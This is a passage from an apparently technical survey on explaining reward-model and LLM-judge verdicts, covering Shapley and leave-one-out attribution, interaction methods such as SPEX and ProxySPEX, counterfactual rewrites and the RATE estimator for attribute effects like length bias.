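Deleting all four phrases lowers the score by 2.3, from 2.0 to −0.3. The Shapley values always add up to this total, while the leave-one-out scores fall short by 1.0, which is the size of the interaction between b and d. The two methods also rank the phrases differently, with phrase a second by leave-one-out score and last by Shapley value.

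### What the Shapley values hide

Someone might add up the Shapley values to predict which deletions reverse the verdict. The response loses if the deletions lower its score by more than 1.0.

| Deleted | Sum of leave-one-out scores | Sum of Shapley values | True cost | Does the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | No |
| a and c | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Yes |
| a and d | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | No |
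| b and c | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 | No |
| b and d | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Yes |
| c and d | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 | No |

The leave-one-out sums are right for every pair except b and d. The Shapley sums identify that pair, but they also wrongly predict that deleting c with either b or d would reverse the verdict, and those two pairs have the highest sums in the column. The Shapley values assign b half of the 1.0 points that b and d carry jointly, but deleting b with c doesn't remove that half.

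The same Shapley values can go with different explanations, as in the toy systems of Fernández-Loría and colleagues. If deleting b or d lowered the score by 0.6 regardless of what else was deleted, the values would stay the same, but four pairs would reverse the verdict instead of two. The deletion sets {a, c} and {b, d} show which pairs reverse it, and that phrase a, last in the Shapley ranking, belongs to one of the two smallest explanations. They don't show why each pair works. Seeing that b and d back each other up, while the effects of a and c simply add, also requires the score drop from deleting each phrase alone. With the four leave-one-out scores and the one interaction, a reader can calculate the scores of all 16 versions of this response.

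### When leave-one-out scores and Shapley values agree

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky state a proposition that leave-one-out scores cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. In that case, a unit changes the score only if it is the first to go, so any single deletion does all the damage there is to do. Their proof divides the orders into two groups. In one order out of every $n$, unit $i$ comes first, and deleting it costs exactly its leave-one-out score. The remaining orders contribute a second amount:

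$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\,\text{cost}(\{i\})+\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R:\ i\text{ not first}}\Big[\text{cost}\big(P_i^R\cup\{i\}\big)-\text{cost}\big(P_i^R\big)\Big]$$

Outside the degenerate case, they argue, the second amount is not zero, so the two measures differ.

The last step doesn't follow. The second amount can be exactly large enough to bring the total back to the leave-one-out score, and it is whenever a unit costs the same in every order. Phrases a and c are examples, with 0.4 and 0.7 on both measures. For a scorer that simply adds up the contributions of its words, all the leave-one-out scores are Shapley values. A correct version is easy to state for scorers whose units interact only in pairs:

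$$\phi_i=\text{cost}(\{i\})+\tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}I(i,j)$$

The two measures agree for a unit if its interactions add up to zero. Few texts scored by a language model are likely to meet this condition for every word, so the two measures usually differ in practice.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also describe the cases where the difference between leave-one-out scores and Shapley values matters most. If two parts of a model do the same essential job and only one is needed, both have leave-one-out scores of zero but equal, positive Shapley values. If the outcome is yes or no, such as a verdict, a leave-one-out score can only mark a unit as critical or irrelevant. They point out that Shapley values can be computed for a group of tokens treated as one unit. Grouping helps leave-one-out scores too. As a single unit, b and d would score 1.2 and rank first. But the investigator has to know which phrases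 to group.

Computing exact Shapley values requires scoring every combination of units, which means over a billion scores for 30 phrases. The usual shortcut is to average over a random sample of orders. With 100 orders and 30 phrases, that takes about 3,000 scores, though Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that the error bounds can be loose. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact values quickly by replacing the language model with a simpler one that looks up similar passages, but the values are exact only for the simpler model.

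Randomness in an LLM judge's output makes interactions harder to measure. *llmSHAP* (2025) describes a trade-off between two ways of handling it. Storing one output for each combination of units saves calls and preserves the formal properties of Shapley values, but may make the model look less random than it is. Sampling each combination repeatedly gives more stable estimates but takes more calls. Interactions need even more runs than single effects, because each one combines four noisy results instead of two. If A wins about 60% of the time and the investigator runs each of the four versions 100 times, the interaction in A's win rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

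### Interaction indices

The interaction of b and d compares the effects of deletions from the complete text. In a longer response, the interaction of two phrases might change when other phrases are missing, and three or more units can interact in ways that no pair of them does. An interaction index summarizes these interactions in one number for each set of units.

The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's interaction over different choices of which other units are present. The Shapley-Taylor index uses similar differences in score, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that it reduces to ordinary Shapley values for sets of one unit. The Faithful Shapley Interaction index fits a formula with a term for every set of units up to a chosen size. Its values are the terms that predict the scores with the least error, using what *TT-FSI* (2026) describes as Shapley weighting.

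For b and d, all three indices give −1.0. They measure what units add to a text, so redundancy gives a negative value. Phrase d adds 1.1 points when b is missing but only 0.1 when b is present. Comparing interactions from different papers requires checking this sign convention first.

Most methods compute an index by listing every set up to the chosen size. Kang and colleagues consider this feasible only up to about 20 units. *TT-FSI* greatly reduces the memory needed for its index, but the running time still more than doubles with each added unit.

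### SPEX

Kang and colleagues avoid listing the sets by assuming that very few of them matter. Their method, SPEX, rewrites the scores of all the versions of a text as a Fourier transform. Let $s_a$ be 1 if phrase a is present and −1 if it is missing, and likewise for the other phrases. The four-phrase response then has the score

$$f=1.10+0.20\,s_a+0.30\,s_b+0.35\,s_c+0.30\,s_d-0.25\,s_b s_d$$

This gives 2.0 with every phrase present and 0.8 with b and d missing. There are 16 possible terms, one for each set of phrases, and ten of them are zero. SPEX assumes this kind of sparsity. It also assumes low degree, meaning that the terms that matter involve only a few units each. Doubling the coefficients of the single phrases gives their Banzhaf values, which are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. A Banzhaf value averages a phrase's effect over random versions of the text. Here the Banzhaf values equal the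 Shapley values because no interaction involves more than two phrases.

SPEX finds the large terms in three steps:

1. It masks words in carefully designed combinations and scores the results. From these scores it computes totals, each the sum of many coefficients. Because few coefficients are large, most totals contain at most one of them.
2. It repeats this with certain words switched between masked and unmasked. A term changes sign if it contains an odd number of the switched words, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the words in the term. SPEX reads the pattern with an error-correcting code, the technique that lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy line.
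3. It subtracts each term it has found from the totals and looks for more.

The main experiments used 31,488 model calls for each text of 93 to 215 words. A reward model that scores 50 texts a second would take about ten minutes to make those calls, but 17 days to test every five-word deletion from a 100-word response. Across the paper, the number of calls per text ranged from 1,008, for very short texts at the coarsest setting, to 43,008, for texts of up to 1,992 words. For texts of up to 14 units, scoring every combination takes fewer calls than the main experiments used.

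To test the method, Kang and colleagues masked words or sentences at random and compared the predicted outputs with the true ones. They used a small sentiment classifier for the reviews and Llama 3.2 3B for the questions. The table shows $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Text | SPEX | LIME | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
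| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions about articles, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| Questions about articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

For the longest reviews, SPEX used an average of 82 terms, fewer than one for every ten words, and still beat LIME. The negative figures for Shapley values are weaker evidence against them than they seem. Shapley values are defined to add up to the total score, which doesn't make them good at predicting the scores of heavily masked texts.

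SPEX also warrants caution because random masking removes about half of a text, and a formula that fits half-empty texts may be wrong about nearly complete ones. Kang and colleagues did run a second, more relevant test, in which they masked the units that each method ranked as most influential. On long inputs, masking SPEX's choices changed the output more than masking those of the methods that don't model interactions.

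In one case study, which resembles a pairwise judgement, they gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and asked whether it was true or false that one should not pull the lever. It wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. The Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model had matched the prompt to the famous version of the problem and answered that instead.

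### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of calls are too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number about tenfold by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If three words matter together, some of the pairs and single words among them should matter too. They checked this on 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For each important set, they measured what share of the subsets with one unit removed were also important, and the average was consistently above 80%. The models in this check were DistilBERT and CLIP, which are much smaller than today's LLM judges and do not generate text.

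ProxySPEX masks units at random, scores the results and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the scores. These are small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. The program then reads the interactions off the trees, and about 200 terms were enough to match the trees' accuracy. The number of calls is

$$\alpha\, n\log_2 n,\qquad \alpha\in\{2,4,6,8\}$$

or between about 1,300 and 5,300 for 100 words. At 50 texts a second, that takes under two minutes. For an LLM judge that gets through one text a second, because each text needs ten runs, the larger number takes an hour and a half.

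Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, a method that fits one weight per unit and no interactions. ProxySPEX's predictions were about 15% to 25% better on average across four data sets. LASSO stopped improving as the number of calls grew, presumably because more data can't make up for the missing interactions.

The most useful part for counterfactual explanations is a search that runs on the fitted formula instead of the model. For any number $r$, an integer program finds the $r$ deletions with the largest predicted effect, which takes negligible time compared with the model calls. An investigator could raise $r$ from 1 until the predicted score falls below the rival's, then delete those units and run the real scorer. In the four-phrase example, this search would find {b, d} if the formula were correct. Choosing the two phrases with the largest single coefficients would give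 c and either b or d, and the response would still win. The set is guaranteed to be the smallest only according to the formula, so the investigator still needs to check it against the scorer by restoring the units one at a time.

The hierarchy assumption works well with redundancy. Although b and d have leave-one-out scores of only 0.1, their coefficients are 0.30, because each matters in the versions that lack the other. The assumption fails when single effects cancel out. For example, deleting one of a pair of brackets leaves an error, but deleting both leaves none, so on average neither bracket has an effect by itself. The trees did poorly in Butler and colleagues' simulations with ten interactions of five units each and no smaller interactions.

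These SPEX and ProxySPEX experiments don't include a reward model or an LLM judge. If a judge's verdict depends on many small effects, the sparsity assumption may not hold, and the first thing to check is how well the formula predicts the judge's scores on texts with only a few deletions.

### Attribution for reward models

Developers have used attribution on reward models mainly to improve training, where a single reward for the whole response does not show which tokens contributed to it.

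*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* fits a formula to the reward model's scores for masked versions of a response:

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i}\phi_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is present and 0 if it is masked. The weights $\phi_i$ come from SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, or from LIME. A softmax function turns them into positive shares that add up to 1, and each token receives its share of the reward. A second procedure, Bayesian optimisation, tries 25 ways of mixing these token rewards with the ordinary one and keeps the mix that does best on validation data.

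The formula has no interaction terms, so the method divides any joint effect among single tokens. The softmax then blurs the differences between them. It converts the Shapley values of the four phrases into shares that range only from 21% to 28%. It also gives a positive share to a token that lowered the score.

The results were mixed. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's responses over those of the same model before reinforcement learning.

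| Reward | HH-RLHF (helpfulness) | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| One reward at the end | 48.7% | 57.6% |
| SHAP | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| LIME | 54.4% | 59.2% |
| SHAP and LIME, optimised mix | 56.3% | 64.8% |

SHAP alone improved results on one data set and worsened them on the other. The optimised mix did better than the ordinary reward on both, but some other mixes did worse than the ordinary reward on UltraFeedback.

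*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* uses leave-one-out scores instead, replacing each token with a null embedding. Doing this separately for every token would take one run of the reward model per token. The paper estimates all the scores at once from the gradient, which measures how the reward responds to tiny changes in each embedding:

$$\mathcal{I}_i\approx \nabla_{e_i}R(E)^{\top}(e_i-e_{\varnothing})$$

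Here $e_i$ is the token's embedding and $e_\varnothing$ is the null token's. The estimate takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, and it assumes that the reward changes linearly from the real token to the null token.

If $\mathcal{R}_s$ is the reward for a step of reasoning, a token in that step receives

$$\mathcal{R}_i=\mathcal{R}_s+\eta\,w_i\,\mathcal{R}_s,\qquad w_i=\frac{|\mathcal{I}_i|}{\sum_j|\mathcal{I}_j|}$$

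with $\eta=0.5$. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with a reward for the final answer alone gave an average score of 48.0 on seven mathematics benchmarks. Adding the step rewards raised it to 50.6, and redistributing them among the tokens raised it to 53.8. Using the end-of-turn token as the null token lowered the result to 50.3, which suggests that the weights themselves matter and that merely making rewards uneven does not help.

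Because the method replaces one token at a time, redundancy distorts its weights. If the four phrases were tokens, b and d would together get 15% of the redistributed reward, although they account for more than half of the total effect on the score. The same would happen in a step with two errors, each enough to make the step wrong. Replacing either one would leave the step wrong, so the reward would hardly change and neither error would get much of the penalty. The method also uses absolute values, so in a bad step it penalises a token that raised the reward as heavily as one that lowered it by the same amount. However, a version that kept the signs did worse, at 52.6.

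A rough explanation of which tokens matter can help a model learn even if it is wrong about many individual tokens, but someone who disputes a verdict needs the explanation of that verdict to be correct.

### When one verdict has several explanations

The number of correct explanations can be very large. Suppose a response leads by 1.0 points and contains ten phrases that each add 0.3 points, with no interactions. Deleting any three lowers the score by 0.9 and deleting any four lowers it by 1.2, so each of the 210 possible sets of four is an irreducible explanation. All the sets are the same size and lower the score by the same amount, so neither size nor the tie-breaking rule of Ramon and colleagues distinguishes them. It is more honest here to describe the whole group, saying that the response won because of ten similar phrases and would have lost if any four of them had been deleted.

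When there are only a few explanations, it is better to report them all. Suppose the explanations are {a, c} and {b, d}, where a is a citation, c is a worked example, and b and d are compliments to the user. Reporting only {a, c} would suggest that the response won on its merits, and reporting only {b, d} that it won by flattery. Both are partly true. Deleting both a and c reverses the verdict, so the response needs at least one of them to win, and the same goes for b and d. Together, the two sets show that the response wins if it keeps a or c and also keeps b or d.

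For any complete list of irreducible deletion sets, the original verdict stands exactly when at least one unit from every set remains, as long as the scorer is monotone. If the search stopped early, this rule may be missing a condition, and if the scorer is not monotone, the rule may be wrong about larger deletions.

When a list of sets is too long to report and has no simple pattern, one option is to report a minimum-size set, then the smallest set that shares no units with those already reported, and repeat until none is left. This shows the reader different reasons instead of variations on one. The report should also give the number of explanations found and how often each unit appears in them. In the example with ten phrases, each phrase appears in 84 of the 210 sets, so none of them stands out.

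How many sets an investigator needs also depends on the purpose of the explanation. A developer who wants to know whether flattery can decide a verdict needs only one confirmed set made up of compliments, while a user who wants to know why their own response lost needs the fullest list available, to see the conditions that the winner met. In both cases, the investigator should settle the rule for choosing sets before looking at them. With 210 to pick from, they could easily find one that supports almost any theory of what the judge rewards.

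## Rewriting an attribute instead of deleting words

Deletion can show which phrases a response needed to win, but some properties of a text don't belong to any one phrase. The refusal "I'm afraid that flight is full, though I'd be glad to look for another" is polite because of "I'm afraid", "though" and "I'd be glad". Deleting all three leaves "that flight is full, to look for another", which is a broken sentence rather than a blunt refusal. Correctness is even harder to change by deletion. If a response gives the boiling point of water at sea level as 90 °C, deleting "90" removes the wrong figure without supplying the right one. Deletion also can't add anything, so it can't show whether a losing response would have won with a source or an example.

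An investigator can instead ask a language model to rewrite the response so that one attribute changes ("make this less polite and change nothing else") and then score the new version. Jiang and colleagues use such rewrites to explain single verdicts, and Reber and colleagues use them to estimate average effects over many texts. Language models rarely change only the requested attribute, which is a problem for both uses.

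### Fifteen rewrites of each response

Jiang and colleagues first drew up a list of attributes. They showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, pairs of responses with their reward model scores and asked which attributes might explain the difference in scores. After grouping similar answers and comparing them with the attributes in existing data sets, they settled on 15: avoiding an answer, appropriateness (which covers politeness and sarcasm), assertiveness, clarity, coherence, complexity, correctness, engagement, harmlessness, helpfulness, informativeness, neutrality, relevance, sensitivity (the presence of personal or private information) and verbosity. Several of these overlap; for example, it is hard to make a response less informative without also making it less helpful.

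GPT-4o then rewrites each response in two steps:

1. One prompt gives it the question, both responses, their scores and the list of attributes. It picks out the words in one response that are relevant to each attribute.
2. A separate prompt for each attribute asks it to make the winning response worse, or the losing response better, in that respect. The prompt tells it to centre the changes on the words from step 1.

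This method produces 15 new versions of each response and takes 32 calls to GPT-4o per pair of responses. The reward model scores all 30 versions, and each is compared with the other original response. Versions that reverse the verdict are counterfactuals, and the rest are semifactuals. In one example, a user asked for advice about school exams. Making the winning response vague lowered its score, but it still won, so that version is a semifactual. Making it encourage cheating made it lose, so that version is a counterfactual.

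Step 1 is meant to keep the rewrites small. Jiang and colleagues tested the prompt with and without the instruction about which words to change, on conversations that annotators had judged for helpfulness. With either version, 80% of comparisons had counterfactuals for both responses. But without the instruction, the share with semifactuals for both fell from 74% to 13%. If nearly every rewrite reverses the verdict, the rewrites can't show which attributes mattered more.

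### How often the rewrites reversed a verdict

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three small reward models from around 2023, made by the open-source project OpenAssistant. Two of them, called v1 and v2, have 0.4 billion parameters each and the same architecture, DeBERTa, but different training data. The third, pythia, has 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers took 150 comparisons from each of three data sets: the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF, where responses are a few sentences long, and HelpSteer2, where they run to about 800 words.

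One baseline used GPT-4o to make 15 random changes to each response. The other used Polyjuice, an older system built on GPT-2, and was not run on HelpSteer2. The table shows the share of comparisons in which at least one version was a counterfactual, with the better baseline's figure in brackets.

| Data set | Winning response | Losing response | Both responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 76% (74%) | 85% (40%) | 69% (26%) |
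| Helpfulness | 81% (97%) | 98% (23%) | 80% (21%) |
| HelpSteer2 | 83% (86%) | 39% (5%) | 33% (4%) |

The method outperforms the baselines only on the losing responses. This is unsurprising, since its prompt includes an instruction to improve the response and the baselines have no such instruction. On the winning responses, random changes did about as well, because most changes to a good answer make it worse. The figure for HelpSteer2 may be low because its responses are long, and improving one attribute around a few words changes little of an 800-word text.

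The rewrites also changed more of the text than the word "centred" suggests. Their average edit distance from the originals was 0.65 on the harmlessness data, 0.61 on the helpfulness data and 0.31 on HelpSteer2. The scale appears to run from 0 for no change to 1 for a completely different text.

### Preference flip rates

To find out which attributes a reward model responds to in general, Jiang and colleagues count how often each one's rewrites reverse the verdict. For attribute $a$ and $N$ comparisons, the preference flip rate of the winning responses is

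$$\text{PFR}_a=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x_i,\,y'_{+,a,i})<r(x_i,\,y_{-,i})\,\big]$$

where $y'_{+,a,i}$ is the winner of comparison $i$ after GPT-4o has made it worse in respect of $a$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The losing responses have a flip rate of their own, which counts how often the improved loser overtakes the original winner. The two can differ a great deal. For v1 on the helpfulness data, the ranking of attributes by one rate was almost unrelated to the ranking by the other.

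The researchers drew 500 comparisons from each data set, kept those on which all three models agreed, and gave the models the same rewrites. They also had a way to check the results, because v2 had been trained on the harmlessness data and the other two models had not. On that data, the rewrites that most often made v2 reverse its verdict on a winning response concerned harmlessness, avoiding an answer, sensitivity and neutrality. Its ranking of the 15 attributes had a correlation of only 0.16 with v1's and 0.10 with pythia's, while v1's and pythia's had a correlation of 0.68 with each other. (The measure is Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.)

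This is good evidence that flip rates can detect a real difference between models, since the researchers knew about the difference independently. However, the difference showed up in only one direction. When GPT-4o improved the losing responses, v2's ranking was fairly similar to the other rankings, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.73.

Comparing flip rates between models or data sets is riskier, because the rates depend on the margins. Suppose a rewrite lowers every winner's score by 1.0. If half of the winners lead by 0.5 and half by 2.0, the flip rate is 50%. If they all lead by 2.0, it is zero, although the reward model is equally sensitive to the attribute. On HelpSteer2, improving the losing responses reversed pythia's verdicts much more often than the other models', whichever attribute was involved. Smaller margins relative to pythia's scale of scores could produce this pattern on their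 own. Ranking attributes within one model and data set is safer, because the margins are the same for every attribute.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a given comparison may have no counterfactual, and that it would be better to link the rewriting more closely to the model they want to explain. GPT-4o receives the two original scores but no feedback on its rewrites. The researchers also point out that a winning response that was rewritten to be worse counts as a semifactual whether it loses some of its lead or scores higher than before. In one example of a higher score, a user asked about betting on dog fights, and the winning response avoided the question. Adding either disrespectful language or incorrect information to that response raised its score from v2.

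### Comparison with a neutral paraphrase

A flip rate also needs a baseline. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Its answer changed in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they paraphrased a sentence of the question. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

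One paper argues that no edit can change an attribute on its own, because the attribute always comes with particular words. It proposes comparing the edit with a paraphrase that preserves the meaning and changes about the same share of tokens. When it reanalysed an earlier study of medical decisions with this control, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect of gender or style. A clear gender bias remained under the same control when the task was to guess people's occupations from their biographies, so the control does not erase every effect.

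Without such a control, a flip rate of 40% for politeness might mean that the reward model values politeness, or that 40% of all rewrites by GPT-4o would have reversed the verdict. The random changes that Jiang and colleagues used as a baseline are an imperfect substitute because they could alter the meaning. Still, on the helpfulness data they changed the meaning only slightly more than the attribute rewrites did, and at least one of the 15 random changes reversed the verdict on the winning response in 84% of comparisons. A reversal alone is therefore weak evidence of which attribute was responsible.

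Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that reward models systematically raise or lower scores according to how closely a text resembles the writing of particular language models. This makes the control more important, because when GPT-4o rewrites only one of the two responses, any reward or penalty for GPT-4o's style becomes part of the attribute's apparent effect.

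Fein and colleagues also tested v2 on school mathematics. It did no better than chance at preferring correct answers of about 170 words to incorrect ones of similar length. After a language model expanded the correct answers to an average of 477 words, v2 preferred them at a high rate. So if GPT-4o makes a losing response more informative and v2 then prefers it, the reason may be the added length rather than the added information.

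The same control works for a single verdict. If a less polite version of response A loses to B, the investigator can have the same language model write ten neutral paraphrases of A that change about as many words. Politeness is a plausible explanation if none of the paraphrases loses, but not if four of them do.

### Why one rewrite gives a biased average

One way to estimate an attribute's average treatment effect is to label responses and subtract the average score of those without the attribute from the average score of those with it. This estimate is biased if the attribute tends to occur together with something else that also affects the score. For example, if angry reviews contain more typos than happy ones, the difference in scores will include the effect of the typos.

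Rewriting each response and comparing it with the original seems to solve the problem, because both texts then have the same topic and content. But the rewriter usually tidies up as it goes. GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. Let $\tau$ be the true effect and $p$ the share of texts that have the attribute. Let $e_1$ be the average gain in score from the unrequested changes to texts with the attribute, and $e_0$ the gain for texts without it. For texts with the attribute, the original minus the rewrite gives $\tau-e_1$. For the others, the rewrite minus the original gives $\tau+e_0$. If these gains simply add to the score, the average over all the texts is

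$$\hat\tau_{\text{single}}=\tau+(1-p)\,e_0-p\,e_1$$

The errors cancel if half of the texts have the attribute and the rewriter improves both halves equally, but not if one half has more typos to correct.

Reber and colleagues built exactly this situation to see what would happen. They took film reviews and added typos only to those that begin with a vowel. Whether a review begins with a vowel should make no difference to its score, so the true effect is close to zero. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to begin with the other kind of letter, and rewrote the result to change it back. These are two of the reviews they show:

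| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with "It", 30% of words have typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 | −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 |
| Begins with "My", no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 | −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1 |

The first rewrite of the "It" review begins with "Great" and also has no typos, and the lack of typos raises its score by 2.0 points. Someone who compared only the original and this rewrite would conclude that beginning with a vowel lowers a review's score by 2.0 points. The second rewrite begins with "It" again but still has no typos, so comparing the two rewrites shows that beginning with a vowel has no effect.

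### Rewriting twice

This is the idea behind RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. Write $\text{Re}(y,w)$ for a rewrite of response $y$ that has the attribute if $w=1$ and lacks it if $w=0$. For each response, RATE computes

$$D=\begin{cases}R\big(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-R\big(x,\text{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute}\\[4pt] R\big(x,\text{Re}(y,1)\big)-R\big(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

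and averages the results. The original response never enters the formula, so both texts in each comparison have been through the rewriter. Averaging only over responses that had the attribute shows what they would lose without it, and averaging over the rest shows what they would gain. Reber and colleagues found that these two averages can differ substantially, so an investigator should decide which one answers the question.

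RATE provably gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The properties of a response consist of the attribute $W$, the properties $Z$ that the rewriter never changes (such as the topic), and the properties $\xi$ that it may change by accident (such as spelling).

- **Errors do not depend on the direction.** Each rewrite draws new values of $\xi$ from the same distribution, whether it adds the attribute or removes it.
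- **Errors add to the score.** The reward is a sum of two parts, $R=R_{W,Z}(x,W,Z)+R_{\xi}(x,\xi)$, so accidental changes are worth the same with the attribute as without it.

For the proof, the second assumption lets us write $D$ as the change in $R_{W,Z}$ plus the difference between two values of $R_\xi$. Under the first assumption, those two values have the same average, so their difference averages to zero. This leaves only the effect of $W$, which is the same for the original text as for the rewritten ones under the second assumption.

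### Tests with a known answer

In the full experiment with vowels, Reber and colleagues gradually raised the percentage of words with typos. The simple comparison of averages and the single-rewrite method both estimated a growing penalty for beginning with a vowel, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero throughout.

Their next test replaced the reward model with a small classifier that detects whether a film review is positive. The length of a review should hardly affect the classifier's output. They selected reviews to gradually strengthen the correlation between length and positivity, until every long review was positive and every short one negative. Comparing the averages for long and short reviews then gave a large estimated effect of length. Rewriting each review once gave an estimate near zero that drifted downwards as the correlation grew, while RATE's estimate stayed the same.

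The third test used a real reward model, ArmoRM, and varied how often helpful responses were also complex. The true effect of helpfulness is unknown here, but it should not depend on which responses the researchers select. RATE's estimate was again the most stable, though the estimate from a single rewrite was nearly as stable.

These tests show that a second rewrite removes errors that bias the first. They are weaker evidence on whether the errors' effect on the score simply adds to the attribute's effect. In the vowel experiment, the attribute has no effect with or without typos, so the experiment can't show whether typos would change the effect of an attribute that has one.

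### When the errors do not add

Additivity could easily fail for attributes that people care about. Suppose a reward model likes long answers if they are laid out as lists but dislikes long blocks of plain text, and gives these scores:

| | Plain text | List |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Long answer | 1.0 | 3.0 |

An investigator wants to measure how length affects the scores of plain answers. Long ones score 1.0 and short ones 2.0, so the true effect is 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0. The rewriter turns everything into a list, whether it is lengthening or shortening, so its errors do not depend on the direction. RATE therefore compares a long list with a short one and reports 3.0 − 2.5 = +0.5, which has the wrong sign. More data would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. The 1.5-point error is the interaction between length and layout. Comparing each original with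 a single rewrite does not recover the true effect either. It gives 1.0 − 2.5 = −1.5 for the long originals and 3.0 − 2.0 = +1.0 for the short ones.

RATE's estimate is correct for answers formatted as lists, and it may be the more useful number if the reward model will mostly score chatbot answers in that format. An investigator could check for the problem by using a program to remove the list formatting from every rewrite and seeing whether the estimated effect of length changes.

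The assumption about direction can fail too. If the first rewrite of the "It" review had corrected only some typos and scored −6.1, and the second had corrected the rest and scored −5.6, RATE would have reported an effect of +0.5 where there is none. Adding an attribute may also be easier than removing one. In *RewardExplainer*, GPT-5-mini rated ordinary rewrites 9.38 out of 10 for adding an attribute but only 7.97 for removing it. Reber and colleagues describe their assumptions as sufficient conditions that show the method can work, and they do not claim that the assumptions always hold.

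Other methods that rely on rewrites either make stronger assumptions or only bound the error that faulty rewrites cause. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) assumes in its theory that changing an attribute relevant to quality leaves the irrelevant ones unchanged. *VoirDire* (2026), a paper on combining the verdicts of LLM judges, uses rewrites to identify the directions in which irrelevant attributes push the judges' outputs. It proves that the error in those directions is at most $2\rho/\lambda$, where $\rho$ bounds the effect of faulty rewrites and $\lambda$ measures the strength of the intended signal. If $\rho$ is a tenth of $\lambda$, the error is at most 0.2 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. So rewrites need not be perfect, but an attribute with a weak effect requires much cleaner rewrites than one with a strong effect.

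### Is length bias real?

Comparing average scores suggested that several leading reward models from 2024 strongly favoured long responses. Using RATE, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects, and they suggest that the apparent length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. One of the models was OffsetBias, whose developers had tried to remove such biases from an earlier model. By RATE's estimate, they had reduced length bias less than it first appeared, and may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

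The paper reports ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly drawn answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations, and for their rewrites. Across these eight, the estimated average effect of length is 0.019 using one rewrite per answer and 0.002 using RATE. One answer, a hastily typed list of the advantages of solid-state drives, scored 0.134. GPT-4o's longer version put the items on separate lines and scored 0.174. When GPT-4o shortened that version, it kept the layout and scored 0.163, so about three quarters of the apparent gain from length remained after the extra length was removed. Eight answers are too few to say much about the average, but this one shows how tidier formatting can be mistaken for an effect of length.

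Later studies have not settled the matter. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied the same double rewriting to four newer reward models. GPT-4o lengthened answers to 100 questions and then shortened them again. On average, the reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. A model indifferent to length would choose the longer version about half of the time, so the preference is fairly mild and compatible with RATE's small effects. The reward models differed more from people, who mostly disliked the padding, than from an indifferent model.

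Fein and colleagues found significant effects of length in all five reward models they tested, including several recent ones from the Skywork series. The old DeBERTa model rewarded long answers, while several newer models penalised them, sometimes so heavily that they preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The researchers attribute the penalty to training data that developers had selected to discourage long-winded answers. Findings about length bias therefore apply to the models studied, and results from 2024 are a poor guide to those from 2026.

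Part of the disagreement may be about what "length" means. Lengthening an answer can add useful detail or padding, and the effect depends on which it adds. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two methods that reduced the correlation between reward and length. Both more than doubled the error rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response, presumably because the extra text contained information. An answer that GPT-4o has shortened and lengthened again may contain padding where the original had facts. RATE would then measure the effect of padding, and longer answers written by people could still score higher because of their content.

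### Errors that a second rewrite keeps

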